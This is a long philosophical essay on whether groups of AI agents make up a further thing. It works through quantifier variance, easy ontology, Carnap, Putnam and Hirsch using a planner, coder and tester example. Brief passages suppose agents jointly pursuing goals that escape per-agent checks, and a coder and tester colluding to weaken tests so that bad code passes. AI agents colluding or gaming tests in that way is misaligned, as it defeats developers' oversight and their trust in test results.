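# Is it only a matter of words whether an AI collective exists? Quantifier variance and easy ontology

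## What it would mean for a dispute about AI collectives to be verbal

Ontology is the branch of philosophy that asks what exists. One of its long-running disputes is about when, if ever, several things make up one further thing. Some philosophers, called deflationists about ontology, think disputes of this kind are shallow because the disputants differ only over words, face a practical choice about how to talk, or have missed an easy answer. Deflationist views include quantifier variance, Eli Hirsch's thesis that "there is" can mean different things in different languages, and easy ontology, Amie Thomasson's method of settling questions of existence by short and trivial arguments.

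The same dispute can arise over the groups of AI agents that developers run. AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that work through a task in many steps with little supervision. An AI collective is a group of interacting AI agents that people speak of as one thing, calling it "the swarm" or "the system". Anyone can use the term "AI collective" without assuming that such a thing exists or that it is an agent.

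In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, list large multi-agent collectives as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They informally describe superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. On this route, the system would consist of many agents, perhaps none of them superintelligent alone. Safety researchers also fear that several simple agents may jointly act as one agent with goals that none of them has. Checking the agents one by one might then reveal nothing wrong. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) attempts to define when several individuals make up a single agent, a case that earlier formal definitions of agency left out.

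If it is only a matter of words whether the collective exists, the fear may also concern only words. That depends on exactly what our choice of words settles.

### A planner, a coder and a tester

Three AI agents share the task of adding a payment page to a website. The planner breaks the job into steps, the coder writes the code, and the tester runs it and sends failures back to the coder until none remain. Three people read the complete log and agree about every message, file and test. Someone then asks them what things exist in this case.

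The universalist says that there are the three agents and also the thing they make up, because universalism is the view that any things whatever make up a further thing. The nihilist says that there are the three agents and nothing else. Nihilism is the view that no things ever make up a further thing, so that only partless things exist. The restrictivist, who thinks that some things make up a further thing and others do not, wants to know how the agents interact before answering. (A strict nihilist would deny that there are AI agents either, since a running program depends on hardware with many parts. The example treats the agents as if they were partless, to keep one question in view at a time.)

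Peter van Inwagen's *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987) gave this dispute its modern form. The dispute is about composition. Some things compose a larger thing when each of them is a part of it, no two of them share a part, and every part of the larger thing shares a part with at least one of them. Because of the last condition, the planner, the coder and the tester would not compose the larger thing if the website's database were also a part of it, since the database shares no part with any of them.

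Van Inwagen then asked what one would have to do to some non-overlapping objects to get them to compose something. He named this the Special Composition Question. An answer must state when composition happens but need not explain what composition is, much as one can learn that every number except zero has a reciprocal without learning what a reciprocal is.

Restrictivists must say when objects compose something, and van Inwagen rejected the obvious answers. Suppose that objects compose something whenever they touch. Then two people who shake hands create a new object, which ceases to exist when they let go. Van Inwagen did not believe that they create one, even if paralysis locks their fingers together or glue holds their palms. A restrictivist about AI agents who says that exchanging messages is enough faces the same problem, since a single automated greeting would then create a new thing.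 Van Inwagen later accepted the view that things compose something only when their activities constitute a life, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* calls organicism. On that view, the planner, the coder and the tester compose nothing unless their software project counts as a life.

Universalism needs no such condition. It holds that any things whatever compose something, which has the odd consequence that their arrangement makes no difference. On this view, two people who shake hands don't create a new object. The object they compose already existed when they were on different continents, and the handshake only connected its parts. Likewise, the universalist's fourth thing did not begin when a developer connected the planner to the coder and the tester. It existed as soon as all three did, and so did a thing made of the planner, the coder and some airline's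 booking agent that neither of them will ever contact. We therefore can't infer from a universalist's "yes" that the agents coordinate.

Van Inwagen asked this question about material objects, and he said he did not understand how a person and a colour could be parts of one object. The question fits AI agents if we identify each agent with the hardware that runs it at the time. Otherwise we have to stretch the word "part" beyond his use of it.

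Van Inwagen also anticipated the deflationist's suspicion. He wrote that when the cue ball rebounds from the eight ball, one might suspect it is simply a matter of convention whether the two briefly make up an object. He rejected that suspicion in the case of the handshake. He was convinced that the contact theory is false and that convention has nothing to do with its falsity, though he admitted he could not prove the theory false, since he knew of no more plausible premises from which to derive that conclusion. When premises run out this early in a dispute, it is fair to ask whether the two sides differ only in how they talk.

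### Banning the disputed word

William James gives a well-known example of a dispute about words. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always facing him with the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Nobody disagrees about where the man or the squirrel was. In a merely verbal dispute like this one, the two sides disagree only about words, and each speaks truly in its own sense of them.

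David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), thinks a definition along these lines catches too few cases. Suppose both parties use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it, and the community uses it in the compass sense. Then one party is mistaken. Their argument is still pointless, because it arises wholly from a disagreement about what the phrase means, which is what Chalmers thinks makes a dispute verbal.

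His test for such disputes is the method of elimination. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence without it over which they still disagree, where this disagreement is part of the original one. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement over it is not itself verbal, the dispute was about more than the word. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, with one exception. In the argument over Pluto, it is hard to find anything left without the word "planet" except a disagreement about how astronomers ought to use it. But people who argue over whether free will is compatible with determinism may find, after giving up the term "free will", that they still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for anything.

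Two engineers might have a verbal dispute over whether the planner, the coder and the tester are a team. One calls any agents with a shared task a team, and the other uses the word only for agents that adjust their plans to one another. If they stop using the word "team", their dispute ends, because they agree about who had which task and who adjusted to whom.

The universalist and the nihilist are harder to reconcile. Someone could argue that a collective is by definition a collection of agents that work together, so if these agents work together, there is a collective, and a nihilist who denies it must mean something else by "collective". Theodore Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, rejects the same argument about tables. A definition states what a thing must be like to count as a table, but it doesn't establish that any such thing exists. So the nihilist can accept the definition of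 "collective" word for word and grant that there are agents that work together, but deny that any single thing is a collection of them.

Sider, who believes that disputes about composition are as substantive as the question whether there is life on other planets, adds that the disagreement remains even without any such noun. In a world with exactly two partless objects, the universalist accepts the sentence "there are at least three things", and the nihilist rejects it. For the planner, the coder and the tester, the sentence would be "there are at least four things". Written in logic, either sentence contains only the existential quantifier (∃, "there is"), the identity sign and connecting words such as "and" and "not". If the two sides mean different things by any part of it, they mean different things by "there is".

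So we should ban that expression along with "exists", and Chalmers tries this. He lets "exists₁" range over partless things only, then introduces "exists₂" so that a table exists₂ whenever there exist₁ partless things arranged as a table. If we apply this to the example, the universalist and the nihilist agree that no collective exists₁ and that one exists₂. By the test, their dispute should then be verbal. But both will object that they still disagree about whether the collective exists, without any subscript, and that the ban has only removed the words they need to say so.

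Chalmers calls this exception vocabulary exhaustion, and he calls a substantive dispute bedrock if nobody can restate it in more basic terms. He compares it to morality, where two people may agree on every nonmoral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. Their lack of other words for the disagreement does not make it seem verbal.

The test therefore cannot show by itself that the dispute over composition is verbal. Chalmers thinks the argument between Hirsch and his opponents depends on a prior question, whether there is one privileged, bedrock concept of existence. He thinks a concept can only rarely be defended as bedrock ("car" cannot, for example), though he lists existence among the candidates. According to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, anyone who calls a dispute merely verbal also bears a heavy burden of proof when the disputants are philosophers,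 because philosophers tend to choose their words with care.

### Group, further thing, agent

People who ask whether an AI collective exists may have questions other than composition in mind. Brian Epstein (2018), in *Social Ontology*, lists as separate questions whether human groups exist at all, whether a group is distinct from the collection of its members, and whether it can believe, intend or act. For the three agents, the corresponding questions are whether there is a group, whether the group is one further thing, and whether it is an agent. Someone can answer any one of these and leave the others open.

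The nihilist can accept the sentence "there is a group at work on the payment page" as a plural description, which refers to several things acting together but not to a further thing they make up. Van Inwagen's logical notation has variables for this purpose. They work like the pronoun "they", so "they are cooperating" can be expressed without referring to a single thing as "it". The sentence about the group would be false if the agents had never worked together, and whether they did is a matter of fact recorded in the log.

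The question of composition is whether the group is one further thing besides its members. The universalist and the nihilist already agree on the log, so adding entries to it would not settle the question between them.

A group agent is a group that has its own goals and picture of the world and acts on them. Many groups are not group agents. Andreea Popescu (2021), in *The Easy Approach to Group Agency*, gives the example of all the people who had side effects from a COVID-19 vaccine. The object that universalists say is made up of the planner, the coder and the airline's booking agent is also a poor candidate, even for someone who is sure it exists.

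When Chalmers's test is applied to agency, some disagreement remains. Suppose two people disagree about whether the three agents form a group agent whose goal is to get code past the tests by any means, including weakening the tests. If they stop using the words "group", "agent" and "goal", they still disagree about what will happen when a developer makes the tests stricter. One expects the coder and the tester to find a way to let bad code through, and to do so again after the developer replaces any one of the three agents. The other expects an honest list of failures. One of them will be wrong, and a nihilist or a universalist could accept either prediction.

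*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* rests on the similar idea that a group counts as a collective agent if treating it as one helps to predict its behaviour. Much of the older philosophical literature requires more, for instance that the members form mental models of one another. Because the forecasts do not depend on which standard is chosen, two researchers who hold these different standards could agree on every forecast and still have a partly verbal dispute over the word "agent".

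### Carnap, Hirsch and Thomasson

Deflationists agree that the universalist and the nihilist are wasting their effort on composition, but give them different advice.

Rudolf Carnap held in 1950 that questions of existence have true or false answers only inside a linguistic framework, meaning a set of rules for talking about a kind of entity and for testing claims about it. On his view, the question whether collectives really exist has no true or false answer outside any framework, and we can only ask the practical question of whether to adopt a framework for talking about them.

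Hirsch holds that each side is right in its own language. As Chalmers paraphrases him, if the universalist lived among people who all talked as she does, and the nihilist among people who all talked as he does, then on a correct interpretation each would grant that both speak truly. It does not follow that talking creates or destroys anything. If English speakers adopted the nihilist's language, the sentence "there are no tables" would be true in it, but there would be just as many tables as before. *Quantifier variance* calls inferring otherwise "a simple use-mention error", a confusion between a word and what it stands for.

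Thomasson denies that the two sides use "exists" in different senses. She holds that the word has one meaning, and that things of a kind exist just when the application conditions of the word for that kind hold. These conditions are the rules that settle when the word applies. Her example in *The Ontology of Social Groups* (2019) is the faculty senate at the University of Miami, which of course exists, since the charter of faculty rights protects it, nobody has disbanded it, and it meets monthly.

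On Thomasson's view, if the planner, the coder and the tester meet the conditions for "team" or "collective", whatever those turn out to be, it follows easily that the group exists. A nihilist who grants that they meet the conditions but still denies that there is a group is, she holds, saying something false, so the two sides are not both speaking truly. She treats agency separately, arguing that anyone who doubts that groups have intentions should reject talk of group intentions, not the existence of groups.

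## Three things or seven: Carnap and Putnam on counting

A universalist holds that any things whatever compose something, so the planner, the coder and the tester compose something together, and so does each pair of them. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam built an argument on this in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987). He imagined a world with just three individuals and asked how many objects it contains.

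Let the individuals be our three agents, which we still treat as partless. Someone who counts only individuals answers three, and Putnam called this way of talking "Carnap's language". The other answer comes from mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes that the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski created in the 1910s. In its standard form, any two things have a sum, an object made up of exactly those two. Putnam's "Polish logician" therefore counts seven objects:

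1. the planner
2. the coder
3. the tester
4. the planner + the coder
5. the planner + the tester
6. the coder + the tester
7. the planner + the coder + the tester

We can count the objects without listing them, because each agent is either included or left out. Three agents therefore allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 selections, but one of these includes no agents and gives no object, which leaves seven. For *n* partless things the number is 2ⁿ − 1, so ten agents give 1,023 objects and twenty give 1,048,575. The formula also relies on the assumption of standard mereology that objects with the same parts are identical. Without it, seven would only be a minimum.

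The two ways of talking also differ over sentences that don't mention a number. Putnam supposed that one of his individuals was wholly red and another wholly black. "There is an object which is partly red and partly black" would then be false in Carnap's language and true in the Polish logician's. Similarly, if the coder runs on a computer in Dublin and the tester on one in Virginia, the two speakers will disagree about whether anything is partly in Dublin and partly in Virginia, although both know where each computer is.

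Putnam concluded that the number of objects depends on the choice of a language. Once speakers choose Carnap's language, they must answer three, because in that sense of "object" there are three. But Putnam called the question whether sums really exist, asked apart from any such choice, "a senseless one" (quoted in Panu Raatikainen's *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, 2001). He was arguing against metaphysical realism, which he took to include the claim that there is exactly one true and complete description of the world.

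### Questions inside a framework and questions about it

The idea that such questions call for a choice of language goes back to Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950). Carnap wanted to show that scientists who distrust metaphysics may still talk about numbers and properties. He wrote that anyone who wishes to speak of a new kind of entity has to construct a linguistic framework for it.

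Constructing a framework takes two essential steps. Speakers need a general term for the kind, such as "number", and variables that range over the kind, so they can form sentences like "there is a number such that...". Names are not enough, since people say "I have ten fingers" before they have a framework of numbers. By this standard, a developer who nicknames her three agents "the payments crew" has not yet accepted a framework of collectives. She accepts one when she starts to say things like "some collective failed last night" and "every collective has at least two members", with rules for testing them.

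Internal questions are asked within a framework, whose rules determine how to answer them. Some require observation, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on Carnap's desk or whether King Arthur lived. Suppose the planner's messages mention a fourth agent, a reviewer, that nobody remembers installing. The developer can look for a program that ran on a particular machine at a particular time. For Carnap, to recognise something as real is to succeed in placing it among other things at a particular place and time.

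Other internal questions, such as whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, require only logic. "Are there numbers?" is trivial, because the answer follows from "five is a number". If a framework's rules include the principle that any two things have a sum, "Do the planner and the tester have a sum?" is just as trivial.

External questions concern the reality of the whole system of entities. Realists and idealists have argued for centuries over whether the world of things is real. Carnap thought they could not settle it, because being real in the scientific sense means being an element of the system, so "real" cannot meaningfully apply to the system itself. He also imagined a philosopher who believes in numbers arguing with one who does not, but could think of no evidence that both would accept as relevant. He therefore regarded their question as a pseudo-question "until both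 parties to the controversy offer a common interpretation".

On Carnap's view, they can still decide whether to talk in that way. Such a decision is neither true nor false, but facts bear on it, since a language can be more or less efficient for a purpose. Carnap wrote that if the language of things works well, this makes it advisable to accept the language but is not evidence that the world of things is real.

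He separated several things that someone might mean by "Are there (really) space-time points?", and the same can be done for sums of agents:

| Question | Kind | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tester send the code back to the coder? | Internal | The log |
| Is there an object made up of the planner and the tester? (asked in a framework with sums) | Internal | The rules, which trivially give "yes" |
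| Which two-agent object has the parts that exchanged the most messages? | Internal | The rules give three candidates, and the log picks one |
| Are there really such objects, whatever rules we adopt? | External | Nothing, since Carnap finds no factual content in it |
| Shall we adopt words for such objects? | Practical | A decision |
| Would those words make failure reports clearer? | Factual, and a matter of degree | Trying them out |

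In either framework, whether the coder and the tester will weaken the tests to get bad code through is an internal question, so Carnap's view gives no reason to treat it as a choice of words.

### A language or a theory

Raatikainen objects that Putnam confused languages with theories. The universalist can assert that any two things have a sum, and her opponent can deny it, in a shared vocabulary that includes "part" and "sum". (Putnam himself imagined such an opponent, a fanatic called Professor Antipode.) Her postulate raises the count from three to seven, but a speaker can understand every word of it without accepting it. If so, she and her opponent contradict each other, and she needs to give a reason for the postulate.

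Carnap can answer that a framework includes rules for testing and accepting statements as well as a vocabulary. The postulate about sums could be one of those rules, in which case Antipode has adopted a different framework with the same vocabulary.

Scholars disagree about how much a framework contains. Matti Eklund (2009), in *Carnap and Ontological Pluralism*, with some reservations, ascribes to Carnap a position roughly like those of Hirsch and the later Putnam. Elsewhere Eklund takes a Carnapian framework to be simply a natural language, such as English, so that asking an internal question is asking a question in that language. Gabriel Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, disputes that reading. The disagreement matters here because the universalist and the nihilist both speak English. If English is a single framework, their question about sums looks internal.

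The reply on Carnap's behalf depends on a distinction between accepting a statement as a rule of one's language and accepting it because one thinks it is true. The American philosopher W. V. Quine denied that this distinction is sharp.

### Quine's objection

Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true by virtue of its meaning alone. "Every tester tests something" looks analytic, while "the tester found four failures" is true because of what happened. Quine thought no clear boundary separates the two kinds. Suppose developers once took running on one model to be part of the meaning of "agent". Then they build programs that switch models halfway through a task, but still call them agents. They may have changed the meaning of the word or given up a false belief about agents. On Quine's view, there need be no fact about which they did. In the same way, there need be no fact about whether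 the postulate about sums is a rule of the universalist's language or one of her beliefs.

In *On Carnap's Views on Ontology* (1951), Quine also argued that the line between Carnap's two kinds of question can move with the notation. Suppose engineers use small letters as variables for agents and capital letters for sums. Then "Are there sums?" is a question about whether a whole category with its own variables is empty, which resembles an external question. If they use one style of letter for everything, it is a question about whether some of the things have parts, much like the question of whether some of the agents write code. It would be odd if the choice of letters decided whether a question was about facts.

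Carnap reported in a footnote that Quine saw no sharp boundary between questions of meaning and questions of fact, or between accepting the structure of a language and accepting an assertion made in it. He wrote that this view seemed to depart considerably from customary ways of thinking. He added that he and Quine now seemed to agree on how to choose a language, and quoted Quine's advice of "tolerance and an experimental spirit". Many philosophers have followed Quine in rejecting Carnap's distinction between internal and external questions, but Graham Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched.

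Even if the boundary is blurred, it seems we still can't tell from the log whether there are three objects or seven. But without a sharp boundary, Carnap can no longer say that a philosopher who asserts "there are sums" is merely making a decision about language. Carnap credited Quine with first seeing that speakers commit themselves to whatever they let their variables range over. For Quine, this commitment is a belief. If a developer's best theory of her agents uses "some pair" and "every pair", and she cannot restate it without those phrases, then she believes in pairs and could be wrong about them.

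Quine's objection therefore makes the question about sums a genuine one again, to be judged by how well the theories that answer it work. This gives the universalist little support if Raatikainen is right that science doesn't need to assume that any two things have a sum.

### Can both counts be right?

Van Inwagen examined Putnam's argument and found it, at bottom, unintelligible. The difficulty shows when we write out what the first speaker says. "There are exactly three things" becomes:

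∃x ∃y ∃z (x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ y ≠ z ∧ ∀w (w = x ∨ w = y ∨ w = z))

In words, there are an x, a y and a z, all different, and everything is one of them. The Polish logician thinks that the planner + the coder is a thing distinct from the planner, the coder and the tester, so he must deny the last clause. If both speakers use these signs in the same sense, they contradict each other, and "three" and "seven" cannot both be right.

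Van Inwagen holds that they do use the signs in the same sense, because variables are only pronouns, like "it", and their meaning does not change from one kind of object to another. He also has an argument from numbers, which the blog post *Van Inwagen and the Univocity of 'Exists'* (2023) sets out and criticises. Number words mean the same whatever we count, so if one person has thirteen epics and another has thirteen cats, the number of epics is the same as the number of cats. "Exists" is a kind of number word, since to say that cats exist is to say that the number of cats is not zero, so it too has a single meaning.

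The post replies that number words do change their meaning, because there are different number systems. That reply doesn't help Putnam much, because his two speakers both count in ordinary whole numbers. He would do better to grant that "three" and "zero" have fixed meanings and ask what determines the meaning of "the number of things". If "there is" could change its meaning, the totals could change even if the numerals kept their meanings. So the argument from numbers does not prove that "there is" has one meaning.

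Van Inwagen's objection does show, however, that both speakers can be right only if "there is" differs in meaning between them. Putnam accepted this and said the notions of object and existence have many different uses and no single absolute meaning.

### Why one side is not just ignoring things

Speakers often restrict "there is" to the things that concern them. Someone who says "there is no coffee" in an office kitchen is not wrong because there is coffee in Brazil. Perhaps the two counts differ in the same way, and the person who counts three is talking only about single agents, while the person who counts seven includes their sums. This is the right account of a developer who pays a fee for each agent and says that there are three things on the bill. The universalist agrees with her, because she is counting only single agents.

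This account is wrong about the nihilist. If she is ignoring four things, then those four things exist and the universalist is right. The person in the kitchen will agree that there is coffee elsewhere, but the nihilist, asked whether there is anything at all besides the planner, the coder and the tester, says no. If we take her to be speaking of everything, as she intends, the universalist must say that her answer is false. If we insist that she is still speaking only of single agents, her answer is true, but it is not the answer she meant to give.

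Putnam made a similar complaint about a realist reply to his example, that there is one world, like dough, which we can cut into pieces in different ways. He asked what the parts of the dough are. If the realist lists all seven, the list is the Polish logician's own description, so it isn't a neutral account of what the two speakers share.

The nihilist could do the same in reverse. She could say that "there is an object made up of the planner and the coder" just means that there are a planner and a coder. She could then accept the universalist's sentence, but only because she had given it a different meaning from his.

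A deflationist who wants to call the dispute verbal without taking sides has to explain how the nihilist's "there is" could differ in meaning from the universalist's other than by covering only some of the same things. The deflationist also has to explain how we could tell a speaker who means something different by "there is" from one who means the same and is mistaken. Hirsch's explanation starts from charity, the principle that, other things equal, we should interpret people so that their considered statements come out true.

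## Three languages for one group of agents: Hirsch's argument

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, imagines whole communities instead of single philosophers in order to distinguish a speaker who means something different by "there is" from one who is simply mistaken. His first example is an acquaintance who claimed that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. Her claim may be true in her private version of English. Or, on an influential view associated with the philosopher Tyler Burge, her words may mean what they mean in the public language, in which case she has a false belief about cups. Hirsch avoids the issue by imagining a community like ours in which everybody calls glasses cups. In their language, "A glass is a cup" is obviously true. The dispute with his acquaintance is verbal because each side's sentences are true in the language of a community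 that talks that way, and the only remaining question is which language is plain English.

Rohan Sud and David Manley do the same for composition in *Quantifier variance*, with three tribes that differ from us only in what they say about parts and wholes. Suppose that members of three such communities read the log of our planner, coder and tester:

- Speakers of Universalese say "there is something that the planner, the coder and the tester make up". They say the same about the planner, the coder and the airline's booking agent.
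- Speakers of Nihilese say that there are a planner, a coder, a tester and a booking agent, and that no agents ever make up anything.
- Speakers of Restrictese say that several agents make up something exactly when they are working together. They accept a thing made up of the planner, the coder and the tester, but not one that includes the booking agent.

Sud and Manley named the first two languages. Their third tribe follows common sense, but Restrictese has an explicit rule, so its sentences are easier to check.

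### From use to meaning

Hirsch's argument runs as follows:

1. What people's words mean depends on how they use them, and on how they would use them in other circumstances.
2. By the principle of charity, we should interpret each community so that its considered statements come out true, other things equal.
3. A word is an existential quantifier if it plays a certain role in inference.
4. "There is" plays this role in all three communities, but they accept different sentences that contain it. Charity therefore gives it a different meaning in each.

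A charitable interpretation can still count many of people's statements as false. Hirsch and Jared Warren say, in a joint paper also called *Quantifier variance*, that charity at a minimum rules out interpretations on which people say false things inexplicably. Hirsch thinks charity matters most for reports of what people perceive, and for simple statements that anyone who understands the words should be able to judge by reflection.

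Both kinds matter here. Suppose that the coder's computer in Dublin and the tester's in Virginia appear on one monitoring screen, and a speaker of Universalese points to it and says "There is something here that is partly in Dublin and partly in Virginia". If a speaker of Nihilese assumes that he means the same by "there is" as she does, she must conclude that he has misreported what is in front of him and missed something she thinks a moment's reflection would show. His whole community makes such statements all day and nobody corrects them, so it is much more plausible that they mean something else by "there is".

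In other cases, the plausible conclusion is that people are wrong. Hirsch has a friend who believes that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. A community that agreed with this friend would be making the same mistake, not speaking a different language. Its members would take the statement back if they saw the right experiments, and an interpretation that made it true would make their retraction a mistake. Likewise, someone who says that eighteen rows of seven coins make 146 coins would change his mind if he counted them. Hirsch calls this consideration charity to retraction, and he uses it to tell error from a difference in meaning. People are probably mistaken if evidence or argument would lead them to withdraw what they say, but they probably mean something else if nothing would and a sensible interpretation makes their statements true.

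Hirsch therefore applies his argument only to disputes that have reached the stage David Lewis described as "all is said and done", when both sides know every argument and counterexample and neither will move. Lewis thought that even then one side was making a mistake of fact, which Hirsch denies. Matti Eklund, reviewing Hirsch's essay collection *Quantifier Variance and Realism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions a doubt about whether actual debates would remain unresolved at that stage, since a debate can be hard to resolve long before everything has been said. This doubt does not arise for the imagined communities, because we can suppose that their members would never retract their claims.

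### Why the difference lies in "there is"

It is trivial that "there is" could mean different things in different languages. As Eklund points out, it might mean "is green" in one of them. Hirsch and Warren need a reason to count it as a quantifier in all three languages, and they find one in the inferences that speakers make.

From "the tester found a failure" we can infer "there is something that found a failure". Any conclusion that follows from "the tester found a failure" also follows from "there is something that found a failure", provided that the conclusion doesn't mention the tester and the reasoning doesn't depend on any other assumption about the tester. For Hirsch and Warren, a word that obeys both rules for every name and predicate that speakers could add to their language is that language's unrestricted expression for existence.

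All three communities reason in this way, but from different starting points. Suppose speakers of Universalese use the name "Trio" for what the three agents make up. They accept "Trio has three parts" and infer that there is something with three parts. Speakers of Nihilese would make the same inference if they accepted that sentence, but they do not. As a result, the languages also differ over names, and over words such as "refers" and "object". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this spread from the quantifier to the rest of the language "seeping through".

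The communities also disagree over bare counting sentences such as "there are at least four things", so the difference does not seem to lie in the nouns. One could claim that every predicate in Nihilese carries a hidden condition that excludes things with parts, but a condition on every predicate is hard to distinguish from one on the quantifier.

### How one community can interpret another

A speaker of Universalese can easily interpret Nihilese by taking its quantifier to be restricted to things without parts. The rules of Nihilese impose this restriction in every conversation, whereas the restriction in "there is no coffee", said in an office kitchen, depends on the context. So a speaker of Nihilese who is talking about absolutely everything will still say that there are only the agents. She can't accept the Universalese speaker's description of her language, because the sentence "our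 quantifier leaves some things out" is false in Nihilese.

She can't interpret Universalese by saying that its quantifier covers extra things, so Hirsch tells her to look at whole sentences. She and the speakers of Universalese agree that the coder is in Dublin and the tester in Virginia. If she asks, they will tell her that it follows that "There is something that is partly in Dublin and partly in Virginia". She can then treat the principle that any things make up something as if it were a rule of their language. A disputed sentence is true in Universalese if it follows, by ordinary logic, from undisputed truths together with that principle. She can therefore work out, without accepting the principle herself, in what circumstances they will call each sentence true.

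### Modest and strong variance

If the argument succeeds so far, it establishes what Hirsch and Warren call modest quantifier variance. On this view, there are many possible languages with quantifiers of their own, and translating one quantifier as another, word for word, would attribute many false statements to speakers for no reason. Hirsch and Warren emphasise that one can accept this without being hostile to ontology. They count Sider, who thinks that disputes about composition are substantive, among those who accept it.

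An ontologist who accepts modest variance can reopen the dispute by claiming that her language describes reality better than the others. Strong variance rules out this claim by adding that when two quantifier languages are equivalent, neither is metaphysically better. Two languages are equivalent if every sentence of one has a counterpart in the other that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances. The idea behind strong variance comes from the philosopher J. O. Urmson, who wrote that if two sentences are equivalent, neither is "nearer to reality than the other".

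Under strong variance, engineers may still prefer one language to an equivalent one because it is shorter or clearer. One language could also be metaphysically special, but only if its speakers could use it to distinguish circumstances that speakers of the other languages could not. Whether strong variance applies to our communities therefore depends on whether their sentences have counterparts in one another's languages.

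The table pairs some sentences with counterparts in Nihilese and gives each pair's shared truth value in three circumstances. In the first, the three agents write the program together. In the second, the coder writes it alone while the other two do nothing. In the third, nobody ever installed a tester, and the planner and the coder write the program together. We suppose there are no other agents. In Universalese, a collective is anything made up of two or more agents, and it wrote the program if its members wrote it together.

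| Sentence | Counterpart in Nihilese | All three write it | The coder writes it alone | No tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalese: "There is a collective that wrote the program" | "Some agents together wrote the program" | True | False | True |
| Universalese: "There is something that the planner, the coder and the tester make up" | "There are a planner, a coder and a tester" | True | True | False |
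| Restrictese: "There is something that the planner, the coder and the tester make up" | "The planner, the coder and the tester are working together" | True | False | False |
| Universalese: "There are at least four things that are agents or consist of agents" | "There are at least three agents" | True | True | False |

The second and third rows contain the same sentence, but it needs a different counterpart in each. When the coder works alone, the sentence is true in Universalese, where any agents make up something, and false in Restrictese, where only agents that work together do. The last pair uses the arithmetic of Putnam's example, in which three individuals yield seven objects. Two agents yield only three objects, so there must be at least three agents for there to be four objects.

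The sentences in each pair agree in every circumstance because their agreement follows from the rules of the languages. Agreement in three circumstances alone wouldn't prove that they are equivalent.

Plural phrases such as "some agents together" become clumsy in more complicated translations, so Hirsch uses sets, which he assumes all sides in these disputes accept. In Universalese, "There are more collectives than agents" is true of our three agents, because they make up three pairs and one trio. A speaker of Nihilese can translate it as "There are more sets of two or more agents than there are agents". A nihilist who rejected sets as well as collectives would need another way to translate such sentences.

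*Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity* uses Hirsch's principle of charity against him. His interpretations assign to each sentence the possible circumstances in which it is true and give no role to reference. The paper argues that ontologists who speak equivalent languages can then only be arguing about syntax. They probably do not see themselves that way, so the interpretation is uncharitable to them. The objection has some force against a verdict on living philosophers, who insist that they disagree about the world, but less against one on the imagined communities, whose members have no such quarrel.

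### What English says about a swarm

Most philosophers write in English, so Hirsch asks which of the possible languages English is. He answers that English speakers, like the imagined communities, speak a language in which their ordinary statements are true. For example, Hirsch and Warren say that "there are turkeys" and "there are trout" are true in English, but "there are trout-turkeys" is false.

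English is then different from both Universalese and Nihilese. A nihilist who says in English that there are no tables speaks falsely, and so does a universalist who says in English that a trout and a turkey make up something. Each would speak truly in her own language, but only if she gave up the claim to be speaking English. Philosophers speak English too, so their opinions could count as evidence about it, but Hirsch replies that they contradict one another so thoroughly that their opinions cancel out.

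Sud and Manley think that the argument depends on how firmly ordinary speakers hold their views. If people merely find it obvious that there are tables and no trout-turkeys, they could be making a reasonable mistake that they might correct after hearing an argument. The appeal to charity would be stronger if they regarded anyone who disagreed as incompetent in English, which is doubtful. Sud and Manley suggest that the English quantifier might have no determinate meaning on such points.

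English speakers would surely accept "there is a team of agents working on the payment page", and if there were hundreds of agents, they might say "there is a swarm". They would probably deny that the planner, the coder and the airline's booking agent make up anything. On Hirsch's principles, the nihilist who says that there is no team speaks falsely in English, and so does the universalist who says that these three do make something up. English does not match Restrictese either. By the rule of Restrictese, whatever the agents make up stops existing whenever they stop working together, but in English a crew still exists while all its members are asleep.

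This supports the existence of swarms less strongly than the existence of tables. Hirsch restricted his claim to highly visible physical objects, and much of his argument's strength comes from what people say about things they can see. Someone who watches a swarm usually sees a list of messages. Talk of agent swarms is also new, and speakers may not yet have settled what they would say on reflection.

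"There is a swarm" may also be a plural description, meaning only that many agents are acting together. If English speakers use it that way, interpretive charity makes the sentence true without requiring the swarm to be a further thing. To find out whether they do, we would have to ask which other sentences they accept. They might say that the swarm is older than any of its present members, or that the same swarm returned with new agents. A nihilist would need a longer paraphrase for sentences like these.

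### Language-independent things and hard questions

Hirsch and Warren believe that rocks, rivers and electrons exist independently of language and thought, but that some things, such as governments and national borders, depend on people. A team of AI agents also depends on people, because someone has to install and run the agents, but a change in our use of "there is" would not start or stop them.

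Hirsch also thinks that a question can be substantive even if nobody can answer it. Suppose that someone has destroyed every copy of the log, and two developers disagree about whether the tester ever sent the code back. Perhaps no one will ever know, but the dispute is still substantive because no plausible interpretation makes both of them right. Hirsch and Warren mention some disputes about the past as examples.

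Most disputes are like the one about the tester. Hirsch's examples are whether God exists, whether there is life on other planets, and whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) is true. In each case, he says, we have "not the faintest idea" how to interpret both sides as right.

Hirsch also disagrees with Carnap, who treated the dispute over whether there are numbers as a choice of language. Hirsch doubts that this dispute is verbal, because a philosopher who rejects all abstract objects seems to have no counterparts in her own language for complicated sentences about sets of sets of people. Those sentences would be true in some circumstances and false in others, and she would have no way to say which circumstances make them true. He allows that clever logical devices might one day supply the counterparts.

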